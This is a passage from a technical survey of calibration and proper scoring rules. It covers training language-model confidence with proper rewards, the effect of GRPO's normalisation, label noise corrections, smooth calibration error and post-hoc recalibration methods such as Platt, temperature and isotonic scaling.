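Holding the answers fixed avoids the trade-off with accuracy. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions first and then trained only its confidence, with the log score as the reward. The ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to common-sense questions, where it was 0.282 before training and 0.293 after.

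### A linear reward in practice

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used a linear reward for confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with separate rewards for the answer and the confidence, and the confidence reward was minus the absolute difference between c and a target. The target was either whether that particular answer was right, or the share of right answers among eight attempts at the question, or a mixture of both. These are the averages over five mathematics tests:

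| Confidence reward | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (right-or-wrong reward only) | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Squared error, combined with the answer reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Linear, target from the single answer | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Linear, target from the eight attempts | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Linear, mixed target | 60.8% | 0.128 |

With the single-answer target, theory predicts that the linear reward pushes confidence to the extremes, yet its ECE equals that of the squared error. Equal ECE does not show that the linear reward is harmless. A model that only ever states 0 or 1 has an ECE equal to the share of answers it misjudges, so it would have an ECE of 0.138 if it misjudged about 14% of them. The squared-error model is also a weak baseline, because Ma and colleagues report that its confidence collapsed towards extreme values too. An average squared loss for the confidence would have separated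 the two rewards better than ECE does, but they do not report one.

When the target is the share of right answers in eight attempts, the best c is the median of that share, a rough estimate of p instead of 0 or 1. For p = 0.6 the median is 5/8, and for p = 0.8 it is 7/8. This target gave the best ECE of the linear versions on the fairly easy MATH-500 test (0.038) but a poor one on the hard AIME 2025 contest (0.433), so it may have carried over badly to questions harder than those in training.

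### An algorithm that turns proper rewards into linear ones

A proper reward can still lead to extreme predictions if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested GRPO on predicting random yes/no outcomes, with the log score as the reward.

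In a simulation with 20 kinds of question and known probabilities, GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest allowed value whenever the true probability was below 1/2 and to the highest whenever it was above. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
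| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |

Bereket and Leskovec explain that the division gives the penalty for overconfidence less weight once the predictions lie above 1/2. A short calculation shows what it does to the loss. All predictions in a group face the same outcome. Suppose they lie close to some q. If the event happens, their rewards differ in proportion to the slope of ℓ1 at q, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of that slope and leaves only its sign, −1. If the event does not happen, what remains is +1. The average slope is therefore proportional to

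−η + (1−η) = 1 − 2η,

which is the slope of the absolute loss. Any smooth loss with a falling ℓ1 and a rising ℓ0 suffers the same fate, however proper it is.

Ma and colleagues also divide their confidence rewards by the standard deviation, which may help explain the extreme confidences in their experiment. The effect should be weaker there because a group can contain both right and wrong answers.

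### Training language models to forecast

A model that forecasts real events gives no separate answer that it could get wrong on purpose, so a proper score can serve as the whole reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative squared error as the reward. One of its two schemes for unreadable responses gives them a reward of −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5. An honest forecast has an expected reward of at least −0.25, so the model gains nothing by being unreadable. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same score for agents that update their forecasts over time and adds a reward for the correct format. Its analysis shows that this does not change the best forecast, provided that some optimal policy can meet all the format rules.

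*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with proper scores matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. It also calls for comparing this kind of training with a correction fitted after training, using equal data and computing power.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five strictly proper rewards. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and tested it on 965 others. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. None of the five rewards was linear or right-or-wrong, but one, Beta(8,8), comes close to the hinge's behaviour. Its weight is about 3.1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0025 at 0.9 or 0.1, so errors far from 1/2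 hardly matter.

| Reward | ECE | Average squared loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Squared error | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8), weight near 1/2 | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

The Beta(8,8) model had the worst calibration of the five and barely improved on the untrained model's ECE. Only about 28% of the events happened, which means many forecasts should be low, and this reward puts almost no weight on low probabilities. Turtel and colleagues trained most of the models only once, so the small difference between the log score and the squared error may be due to chance.

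## Why a proper loss is no guarantee either

A strictly proper loss guarantees correct probabilities only for the ideal minimiser. A real model can represent only some functions and learns from a finite sample, sometimes with wrong labels. Any of these can make its probabilities wrong.

### Logistic regression on two overlapping groups

According to the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it directly optimises log loss. Błasiok and colleagues quote this claim and give a simple counterexample. Half of the cases are non-events, with a single feature x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are events, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of an event is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

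Logistic regression can only output the sigmoid of a straight line in x. By symmetry, the best-fitting line passes through zero, and a slope of about 1.45 minimizes log loss.

| Feature x | −2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The cases at 0.9 and 1.1 get nearly the same output, although the outcome has a 50% probability in one and is certain in the other. The ECE is about 0.12, and more data would not lower it.

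A calibrated model was available. With a slope of zero, the model outputs 1/2 every time, and the event happens half the time. But its average log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the fitted model, so training moves away from it. (The true probabilities have a log loss of 0.347.)

The calibration slope and intercept don't reveal the problem. They come from fitting a straight line to the model's score, and logistic regression has already fitted the best straight line, so the slope is exactly 1 and the intercept exactly 0.

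### When no function of the output lowers the loss

Błasiok and colleagues replace the requirement that a model be the best of all functions with a much weaker one, that no function applied to the model's output lowers the average loss. For a strictly proper loss, a model meets this weaker requirement if and only if it is calibrated.

To prove this, take all the cases that get the output v, and let c be the fraction of them in which the event happens. Changing v to some other number u changes the average loss of this group to

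c·ℓ1(u) + (1−c)·ℓ0(u),

which is the expected loss for a true probability of c. Since the loss is strictly proper, its only minimiser is u = c. If the model is calibrated, c = v for every output, so no change helps. If it isn't, replacing v with c lowers the loss for every group where they differ.

The proof does not involve η, so a model can meet the condition and still be far from the true probabilities. The base-rate model meets it, but the logistic regression above does not, because mapping its outputs below 0.19 to 0, those above 0.81 to 1 and the rest to 1/2 lowers the log loss to 0.347.

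The condition explains why some kinds of model are calibrated on their training data. A decision tree gives every case in a leaf the same output, so applying a function to its output only relabels the leaves. If training has chosen the best label for each leaf, no function can improve on those labels. Logistic regression can't relabel its outputs freely in this way, so the same argument doesn't apply to it.

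The amount by which a function of the output could lower the loss also measures the miscalibration. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the average of any proper loss is the sum of a calibration error, which the best function of the output removes, and a refinement error, which no function of the output can remove. The slightly underconfident rain model gave outputs of 0.75 and 0.25 when the true probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, and its squared loss was 0.1625. The best function lowers the loss to 0.1600, and the difference of 0.0025 is the square of the 0.05 gap between the outputs and the true probabilities.

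### Smooth calibration error

The condition allows any function, including very jagged ones that a neural network may not be able to represent. For networks that are only roughly calibrated, Błasiok and colleagues restrict the condition to gentle adjustments and use a different measure of calibration error.

ECE is unsuitable because a tiny change in the model's outputs can change it greatly. Suppose the event always occurs in half the cases and never in the other half, and the model outputs 0.5 for all of them. The ECE is 0. If the model instead outputs 0.499 for the first half and 0.501 for the second, the ECE is 0.501.

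The smooth calibration error, or smCE, is the largest value of the average

E[(y − q)·h(q)]

over all functions h that take values between −1 and 1 and never change faster than their input. Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The function h picks out the outputs that are too low or too high, but it must give nearly the same weight to nearly equal outputs. In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by only 0.002, so smCE is about 0.0005.

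Now let the gap be the largest reduction in average squared loss that one can get by changing each output q to q + h(q), with h again changing no faster than its input. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2·smCE.

Both halves follow from expanding a square. Changing q to q + h(q) lowers the squared loss by 2·E[(y−q)·h(q)] − E[h(q)²]. The first term is at most 2·smCE and the second can only reduce the total, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, choose the h that attains smCE and move each output by only smCE·h(q). The loss then falls by at least 2·smCE² − smCE², or smCE². (If this pushes an output outside the range from 0 to 1, cutting it off at the edge lowers the loss further.)

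So if no gentle adjustment can lower a model's squared loss by more than 0.0001, its smCE is at most 0.01. For the timid model, the gap is 0.0025 and smCE is about 0.031, so the inequality becomes 0.001 ≤ 0.0025 ≤ 0.063. The bounds can be loose, but Błasiok and colleagues show that the constants cannot be improved.

Log loss penalises errors near 0 and 1 so heavily that the gap can be far larger than smCE, so the gap needs a slightly different definition for this loss. If it is defined by adjusting the score before the sigmoid by at most 4, instead of adjusting the probability, then smCE is at most the square root of half the gap.

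### The condition for losses that are not proper

The same argument works for a proper composite loss, which is a strictly proper loss applied to λ(q). Because λ is one-to-one, any function of q corresponds to a function of p = λ(q), and vice versa. So λ(q) is calibrated exactly when no function of q lowers the training loss.

If no function of a model's output can lower its loss, the event happens in a fraction λ(q) of the cases with output q. The reliability diagram is therefore the graph of λ, and the raw output is miscalibrated except where λ(q) = q. This is true of the ideal minimiser, but it can also be true of a model far from η.

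In the climate where it rains on 35% of days, a model that ignores the weather readings minimizes the expected cubed error by always outputting 0.423. The correction gives λ(0.423) = 0.35, which is calibrated but as useless as any other base-rate forecast.

If a model fails the condition, applying λ does not make it calibrated. A logistic regression trained with focal loss on the two overlapping groups would still fit a smooth curve to a step-shaped probability, and applying λ would give another smooth curve. Losses that map different probabilities to the same output are also excluded, because they have no one-to-one λ.

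### The overfitting gap

The condition concerns the loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on the training set. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* that the ECE on test data is at most the ECE on the training data plus the difference between them. In their experiments, networks trained with log loss had an ECE close to zero on the training data, even when they still made many errors, so nearly all of the test ECE came from the difference.

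They trained a small image network to tell cars from trucks, repeatedly using the same 10,000 pictures. Early in training, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test data, although more than 20% of the test answers were wrong. Later the training ECE went to zero and the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error rate, as expected for a model whose outputs approach 0 and 1. When they trained the network on fresh pictures throughout, the test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

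They also found that the difference in ECE between training and test data was no larger than the difference in error rate. This is an observation, not a theorem, but as a rule of thumb, a model that is about as accurate on new data as on its training data is probably well calibrated.

The training ECE is not always near zero midway through training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked it in small networks on CIFAR-10 and saw it rise, then fall. With the Muon optimiser, it fell almost to zero while the test ECE stayed high.

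They also report that networks trained with squared error were underconfident, and attribute this to squared error not being proper. But squared error on probabilities is strictly proper. More likely, the networks fitted their raw scores to 0 and 1, and the softmax function, the version of the sigmoid for several classes, then converted these scores to probabilities. With ten classes, perfect scores of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others give the right class a probability of only 0.23. In that case the inverse link caused the underconfidence, not the loss.

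Small models can overfit too. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, study logistic regression when the logistic model is exactly right and there are many more cases than features. For normally distributed features, they prove that the fitted model is overconfident at every output other than 1/2. The error is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of cases, so ten times as much data reduces it about tenfold. In their simulation with 100 features and 2,000 cases, the overconfidence was visible across the whole reliability diagram. They note that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, generally reduces it.

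With more features than cases, calibration depends heavily on when training stops. The model can then separate the training cases perfectly, so its weights grow without limit as training continues. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that if training stops at the right moment, the outputs approach the true probabilities as the sample grows. If training runs to convergence, the log loss on new cases is unbounded and the outputs stay a fixed average distance from the true probabilities. The right moment depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so the theorem does not show how to find it.

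People usually stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Berta and colleagues show for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different times, so the lowest total loss is a compromise that leaves some calibration error. They add that models trained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated, while training for many passes, including fine-tuning pretrained models, brings miscalibration back. Focal loss can offset the resulting overconfidence.

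### What regularised training guarantees

Błasiok and colleagues also give a condition under which training produces a calibrated model. Suppose training minimises the average squared loss plus s times a measure of the model's complexity, and gently adjusting the output of any model in the family gives another model in the family that is at most 1 unit more complex. Then smCE is at most √s.

If some adjustment lowered the loss by more than s, it would also lower the total of loss and penalty, because it raises the penalty by at most s. The trained model already has the lowest total, so the gap is at most s, and the bound on smCE follows. With s = 0.0001, smCE is at most 0.01.

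This explains how depth can help, because a deep network can represent an adjusted version of itself with a few extra layers, which a logistic regression cannot do. The claim that the usual training algorithms behave like this kind of regularised training is a conjecture. The result also assumes that training minimises the population loss rather than the loss on a sample.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, remove the second assumption. They train on a finite set with the ordinary L2 penalty, which is s times the squared size of the model's weights. If the family is closed under gentle adjustments and the size is at most 1, smCE on the training data is at most √(s + e), where e is how far the loss plus penalty is above its minimum when training stops. On new cases, the bound adds a term that grows with the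 family's ability to fit random labels and a term that shrinks like 1/√n for n training cases.

A stronger penalty therefore raises the first term, but it also restricts the family, so results on the training data carry over better to new cases. In experiments with kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities to the training cases, smCE was lowest at an intermediate penalty. Kernel logistic regression showed the same pattern, except that smCE fell towards zero again when the penalty became so strong that the model output the base rate for every case.

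Fujisawa and Futami prove that the closure assumption holds for one common measure of similarity, the Laplace kernel, when there is a single feature. It fails for the same kernel with two or more features, and for the equally common Gaussian kernel with any number. Where it fails, they prove a weaker bound that does not need it. With a kernel whose largest value is 1, this bound would require about 2.7 billion cases to guarantee an smCE of 0.1, even with the best choice of s. The theorem shows that regularised training produces calibrated probabilities with enough data, but it is too weak to guarantee this for a model trained on a realistic dataset.

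### Language models trained on log loss

Large language models come closer to meeting the condition. They learn to predict the next word fragment with log loss, often in a single pass over an enormous amount of text. As Błasiok and colleagues point out, the training loss is then practically the same as the loss on new text, so the models overfit little.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether this calibration extends from word fragments to the meaning of whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence was the fraction of answers in the largest group. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia or factual questions and two sets of math problems.

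Their explanation is again the no-improving-function condition. Suppose a model is 70% confident on certain questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of its top answer on those questions would then reduce its log loss. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the log loss. They also assume, plausibly but without proof, that training on text already makes every such adjustment that is easy to learn.

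An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can work out its likely answer before it starts writing. This gives three predictions, and the experiments agreed with all of them:

| Model and type of answer | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text only, short answer or one sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated, whatever their size |
| Further trained with preferences or rewards | No reason to expect calibration | Often overconfident |
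| Reasoning step by step before answering | No reason to expect calibration | Poorly calibrated on mathematics |

Comparing three related 7-billion-parameter models helps to isolate the effect of the loss. The original model and a version fine-tuned on example responses with log loss were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation, was clearly miscalibrated. That method trains on pairs of better and worse responses and does not use a proper loss.

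Step-by-step reasoning can also make models underconfident. On school mathematics problems, the models trained only on text almost always had the right answer as their most common one, but that answer's share was well below 100% because many of the 50 attempts ended in a different answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models for which this worked well tended to be calibrated, which supports their explanation. These results all concern only confidence in the top answer, which can look right even when the probabilities of particular answers are wrong.

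### Wrong labels

A proper loss returns the probability of the recorded label. The earlier formula for randomly flipped labels assumed that events and non-events are equally likely to be recorded wrongly, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives the general version. If a fraction a of events are recorded as non-events, and a fraction b of non-events are recorded as events, the recorded probability is

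(1 − a − b)·η + b.

If 10% of the labels in each class are flipped, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82 in the recorded labels. If 10% of ill patients are recorded as healthy and 2% of healthy patients as ill, a true risk of 1% becomes 2.9%.

A reliability diagram does not show this error if the test labels have the same flips. Among cases with the output 0.82, the recorded label is "yes" 82% of the time, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Recalibrating on such labels doesn't help either. *LWCal* (2026), which covers nine tabular tasks and three kinds of model, reports that standard recalibration methods can be unreliable when their labels are corrupted.

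Anyone who knows the flip rates can easily invert the formula to get (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. With several classes, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the same step as multiplying by the inverse of a matrix of flip probabilities.

One can also correct the labels instead of the output. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses this approach, which goes back to Natarajan and colleagues in 2013. If 10% of labels are flipped, a recorded 1 becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.125. These values average to the true label over the flips, and log loss is linear in the label, so the expected loss is the same as with clean labels.

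However, a label of 1.125 gives a loss of −1.125·ln q + 0.125·ln(1−q), which goes to minus infinity as q approaches 1. A network that can fit each case separately would therefore push its outputs to the extremes. The method is safer for fitting a correction with one or two parameters, which is how the paper uses it.

### A non-proper loss that undoes wrong labels

Flipped labels squeeze probabilities towards 1/2, so a loss that stretches them away from 1/2 might undo this. Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2022) develop this idea in *Being Properly Improper*. They call a loss "twist-proper" if, for any corruption of the true probability, some setting of the loss's parameters makes its minimiser equal to the true probability. A proper loss with no adjustable parameters cannot do this, because its minimiser is always the corrupted probability.

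They prove that a loss they call α-loss is twist-proper. For α of at least 1, it is generalised cross-entropy with k = 1 − 1/α, whose minimiser has the odds of the recorded probability raised to the power 1/(1−k). To turn 0.82 back into 0.9, the odds must rise from 4.56 to 9, so the power has to be

ln 9 / ln 4.56 ≈ 1.45,

which gives k ≈ 0.31. For corruptions that move probabilities to the wrong side of 1/2, such as flipping more than half the labels, they extend the loss to negative α.

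The right power depends on η, so a single k cannot restore every probability. With 10% of labels flipped, the minimisers are:

| True probability η | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, k = 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, k = 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

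With k = 0.31, the loss recovers a true probability of 0.9 exactly and gives 0.72 for a true 0.7, instead of 0.66. It still makes a 1% risk four times too high, compared with eleven times for log loss. With k = 0.7, the loss overcorrects and gives 0.90 for a true 0.7.

Sypherd and colleagues prove that if the corruption moves every probability towards 1/2 without crossing it, some fixed k above 0 always gives less extra log loss on clean labels, on average, than training with log loss. The proof does not give the value of k. To estimate it, they first estimate the flip rate from the lowest and highest recorded probabilities. If some cases are certain and 10% of labels are flipped, these are 0.1 and 0.9, and the estimate is √(0.1 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.1. If no case is certain, the estimate is too high.

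Focal loss is not twist-proper, and it worsens the effect of this particular corruption because it also moves probabilities towards 1/2. With γ = 2 and 10% of labels flipped, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.64.

Their experiments used α-loss to train sums of small decision trees on four tabular datasets with corrupted training data. On one dataset, where they flipped each feature with probability 1/2 in half of the training cases, accuracy was 95.8% with α = 4, compared with 88.4% for AdaBoost and 83.3% for XGBoost, two standard methods for training sums of trees. When they flipped labels, the best α rose with the share flipped, as the theory predicts. But these results measure accuracy, so they do not show that the probabilities were restored.

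If the flip rate is known, log loss followed by the linear formula is the better choice, since it restores every probability instead of just one. Generalised cross-entropy is more attractive when the rate is uncertain, or when a few wrong labels would dominate training. Checking the result requires some cases with clean labels. If the test labels are flipped at the same rate, only 82% of the cases to which the k = 0.31 model gives 0.9 are recorded as "yes". That model then looks overconfident even though it is right about the event, while the uncorrected log-loss model looks perfect.

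## What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration can use the inverse link λ, which can be derived from the training loss alone. More often, people fit the correction to cases with known outcomes, which also lets them correct errors that did not come from the loss.

The best recalibration function replaces each output with the frequency of the event among the cases that get that output. If a rain model outputs 0.9 on 200 days and it rains on 160 of them, the function should turn 0.9 into 0.8. Berta and colleagues prove that for any proper loss, no other function of the output gives a lower average loss, and that for a strictly proper loss, every other function gives a higher one. The reason is the same as for the 100 identical evenings, and it doesn't depend on which loss trained the model.

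This function is also the best basis for decisions made from the model's output alone. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues prove that no rule for such decisions does better than comparing the corrected probability with the threshold that follows from the costs. If the corrected probability never falls as the output rises, one can move the threshold instead of correcting the outputs. For a model trained on the cubed error, a threshold of 0.8 on the true probability becomes a threshold of 2/3 on the output. Moving the threshold saves no work, because finding the new one takes the same data as correcting the outputs.

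### Three parts of the expected loss

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected value of any proper loss into three parts. Let q be a case's output, c the event frequency among all cases with that output, and η the case's true probability. For the squared loss, the average loss equals

average of (q−c)² + average of (c−η)² + average of η(1−η).

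The first term is the miscalibration. The second is the grouping loss, which is the variance of η among cases that share an output. The third is the irreducible uncertainty, which remains even if the model outputs η everywhere. The refinement error from the previous section is the sum of the second and third terms.

In the climate with 250 days at η = 0.8 and 750 at η = 0.2, the split looks like this:

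| Model | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Slightly timid (0.75 and 0.25) | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1625 |
| Absolute loss (1 and 0) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Base rate (0.35 every day) | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.16 | 0.2275 |

Recalibration can reduce the miscalibration term to zero, but it cannot reduce the other two terms. It therefore makes the timid model and the absolute-loss model perfect but does not improve the base-rate model, which has the highest loss of the four.

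The third term is irreducible only for a given set of features. Suppose a satellite image could split the wet-looking days in half, with rain certain in one half and η = 0.6 in the other. The irreducible loss on these days would fall from 0.16 to 0.12. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado account for this with a fourth term for information missing from the features.

### Matching the correction to the distortion

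Most corrections work on the log-odds of the output, s = ln(q/(1−q)). Platt scaling, which Platt proposed in 1999, stretches and shifts them:

corrected log-odds = A·s + B.

Fitting a logistic regression to held-out cases, with s as the only feature, gives A and B. Medical statisticians use the same regression to obtain the calibration slope, so the slope used to measure miscalibration is also used to correct it. Temperature scaling is the special case with B = 0 and A = 1/T. Its single parameter is quick to fit because the log loss is convex in 1/T.

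The table of inverses given earlier shows which correction each loss needs. Weighting events by c adds ln c to the log-odds, so it needs only a shift of B = −ln c, which is −2.3 for c = 10. Power losses and generalised cross-entropy multiply the log-odds by a constant, so they need only a temperature. This is T = 0.5 for the cubed error and T = 3.3 for generalised cross-entropy with k = 0.7. If one of these losses is combined with class weights, Platt scaling corrects both distortions.

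Label smoothing doesn't fit this pattern, because its inverse is a straight line in the probability. With α = 0.1, the log-odds need a multiplier of 1.15 when η = 0.8 but 1.66 when η = 0.99. Smoothing raises a 1% risk to 5.9%, and a temperature that is right at η = 0.8 would lower it only to 4.0%. Fitting a line to the outcomes by least squares works better. With enough cases, the line has a slope of about 1.11 and an intercept of about −0.056, and the results are clipped to between 0 and 1.

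Berta and colleagues describe how Platt scaling removes all miscalibration when the scores of events and of non-events follow two bell curves with the same spread. If events and non-events are also equally common and the curves mirror each other around zero, temperature scaling is enough. Beta calibration is slightly more flexible because it gives ln q and ln(1−q) separate multipliers, so the correction can differ between low and high outputs.

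When nobody knows the shape of the distortion, one can use isotonic regression, the bin-merging method from the reliability diagrams, as the correction. Suppose there are five held-out cases:

| Output | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The frequency falls from 1 to 0 between the second case and the third, so the method merges them and assigns both their average. The fitted probabilities then never decrease, but 0.7 becomes certainty on the evidence of two cases. This matters less with thousands of cases, though the highest and lowest outputs can still be exactly 1 and 0, where a single case with the opposite outcome makes the log loss infinite.

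### A known inverse or a fitted one

If the training loss has an inverse link, one could apply that formula instead of fitting a correction. The formula uses no data, so it has no sampling error. A shift fitted on 1,000 held-out cases, 20 of them events, has a standard error of at least 0.23, and an error of that size changes the odds by about a quarter. If the events are known to have had a weight of 10 in training, one can subtract ln 10 from the logit.

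However, the formula is correct only for a model close to the ideal minimiser. It worsened the calibration of overfitted focal-loss networks, and it would fail for the boosted trees whose outputs hardly changed when researchers oversampled the events. A fitted correction is based on the model's actual outputs, so it accounts for the effect of overfitting.

For losses that need only a temperature correction, the temperature required by the loss multiplies with the one required by overfitting. Generalised cross-entropy with k = 0.5 requires T = 2, so if the network also overfits in a way that would require T = 1.5 by itself, the fit should find T = 3. The cubed error requires T = 0.5, so a network whose overfitting would require T = 2 by itself needs no correction. Dividing the fitted temperature by the one the loss requires therefore gives a rough measure of overfitting.

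Temperature scaling can also correct the probabilities that focal loss produces for yes/no events. Komisarenko and Kull found that the exact correction is almost identical to temperature scaling, so fitting T on held-out data works practically as well as using the exact formula.

### Why the fit needs fresh cases and a proper loss

A model looks better calibrated on its training cases than it is on new ones. A logistic regression has a calibration slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0 on those cases, so Platt scaling fitted to them would leave it unchanged however much it overfits. If a network classifies every training case correctly, the log loss on those cases keeps falling as the temperature T goes to zero, so temperature scaling fitted to them would make an overconfident network even more confident. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend held-out data or cross-fitting,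 which divides the data into parts and corrects the predictions for each part with a function fitted on the others.

Fitting the recalibration map with a non-proper loss reintroduces the distortion. If an event happens in 75% of the cases that receive the same output, the best corrected value for those cases is 0.75 under the squared loss or log loss. It is 0.63 under the cubed error and 1 under the absolute loss.

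Minimising the ECE directly is risky. If half of all cases are events, an enormous temperature turns every output into 0.5 and gives an ECE of zero. Minimising it can still work in limited uses. Komisarenko and Kull mention that Mukhoti and colleagues got better calibration by choosing the temperature that minimised the ECE on held-out data, rather than the log loss. This is safer when fitting a single temperature for a network with many classes than when fitting a flexible function.

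*h-calibration* (2025) objects that the usual way of fitting corrections can overfit the held-out cases even with a proper loss. If every case has its own output, an unrestricted function can map each output to that case's outcome and reach zero loss without learning anything. The function therefore needs some restriction, and the choice of restriction matters.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, study how much a function from a given family could lower the average of any proper loss, and which families allow this to be estimated from a finite sample. The estimate is possible for functions that never decrease, but not for functions that merely change slowly, however large the sample. This is so even though the smooth calibration error, which also uses slowly changing functions, is easy to estimate. The difference is that a proper loss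 may put all its weight on one threshold. A slowly changing function can then cross that threshold any number of times by moving nearby outputs a tiny distance, and so match almost any pattern of outcomes.

Isotonic regression, fitted once, provably does nearly as well as the best non-decreasing function for every bounded proper loss at the same time. A hospital can therefore fit one correction without knowing which thresholds its doctors will use.

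### Which corrections work in practice

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and trained model. Most of the datasets are tabular, and the models trained on them range from logistic regression and boosted trees to recent neural networks. The rest are image datasets. For each combination, the researchers fitted every correction on the model's validation predictions, with fixed settings, and evaluated it on the test predictions.

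Post-hoc improvement is the average proper loss on the test data before the correction minus the average after it. It is computed with the squared loss because log loss can be infinite. No function of the output can reduce the refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration. Unlike ECE, this measure penalises a correction that throws information away.

They then ranked the methods by win rate, which is the share of the other methods that a method beats. The uncorrected model took part as one of the competitors. For yes/no events, the win rates were roughly as follows:

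| Models | Best correction | Uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Classical models on tables (832 experiments) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Advanced models on tables (314 experiments) | above 0.7 | below 0.5 |
| Image models (13 experiments) | above 0.8 | below 0.2 |

Averaged over these three groups, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration performed best, followed by a method that fits a spline, which is a smooth curve. The first three are all logistic regressions on the log-probabilities. On the classical models, no method was reliably better than leaving the outputs alone, and binning methods made them worse. On image models, nearly any sensible correction helped.

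Platt scaling did well on the log-odds, but applying it directly to the probabilities, as the scikit-learn library does, made the classical models worse. A sigmoid of a straight line in q cannot leave every q unchanged, so this version damages a model that was already calibrated. Ordinary isotonic regression, whose output is a staircase, did worse than a variant that joins the steps with straight lines. A staircase gives the same probability to cases that the model had scored differently, which adds grouping loss.

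Binning methods scored well in the same experiments when measured by ECE with 15 bins. Choosing a correction by ECE may therefore make the predictions less accurate.

*CalArena* is limited evidence about non-proper losses because its models mostly come from standard training, so their miscalibration is probably due to overfitting rather than the loss. A model trained on the cubed error or with heavy class weights would start with a much larger calibration error and gain more from recalibration, even on tabular data. The benchmark also contains only 13 yes/no experiments on images, and no language models.

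### Cases that share an output

Suppose half the cases have η = 0.6 and the other half η = 0.9. A model that minimises the absolute loss outputs 1 for every case. The event happens in 75% of the cases, so the best correction replaces 1 with 0.75.

| Output | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.165 | 0.25 |
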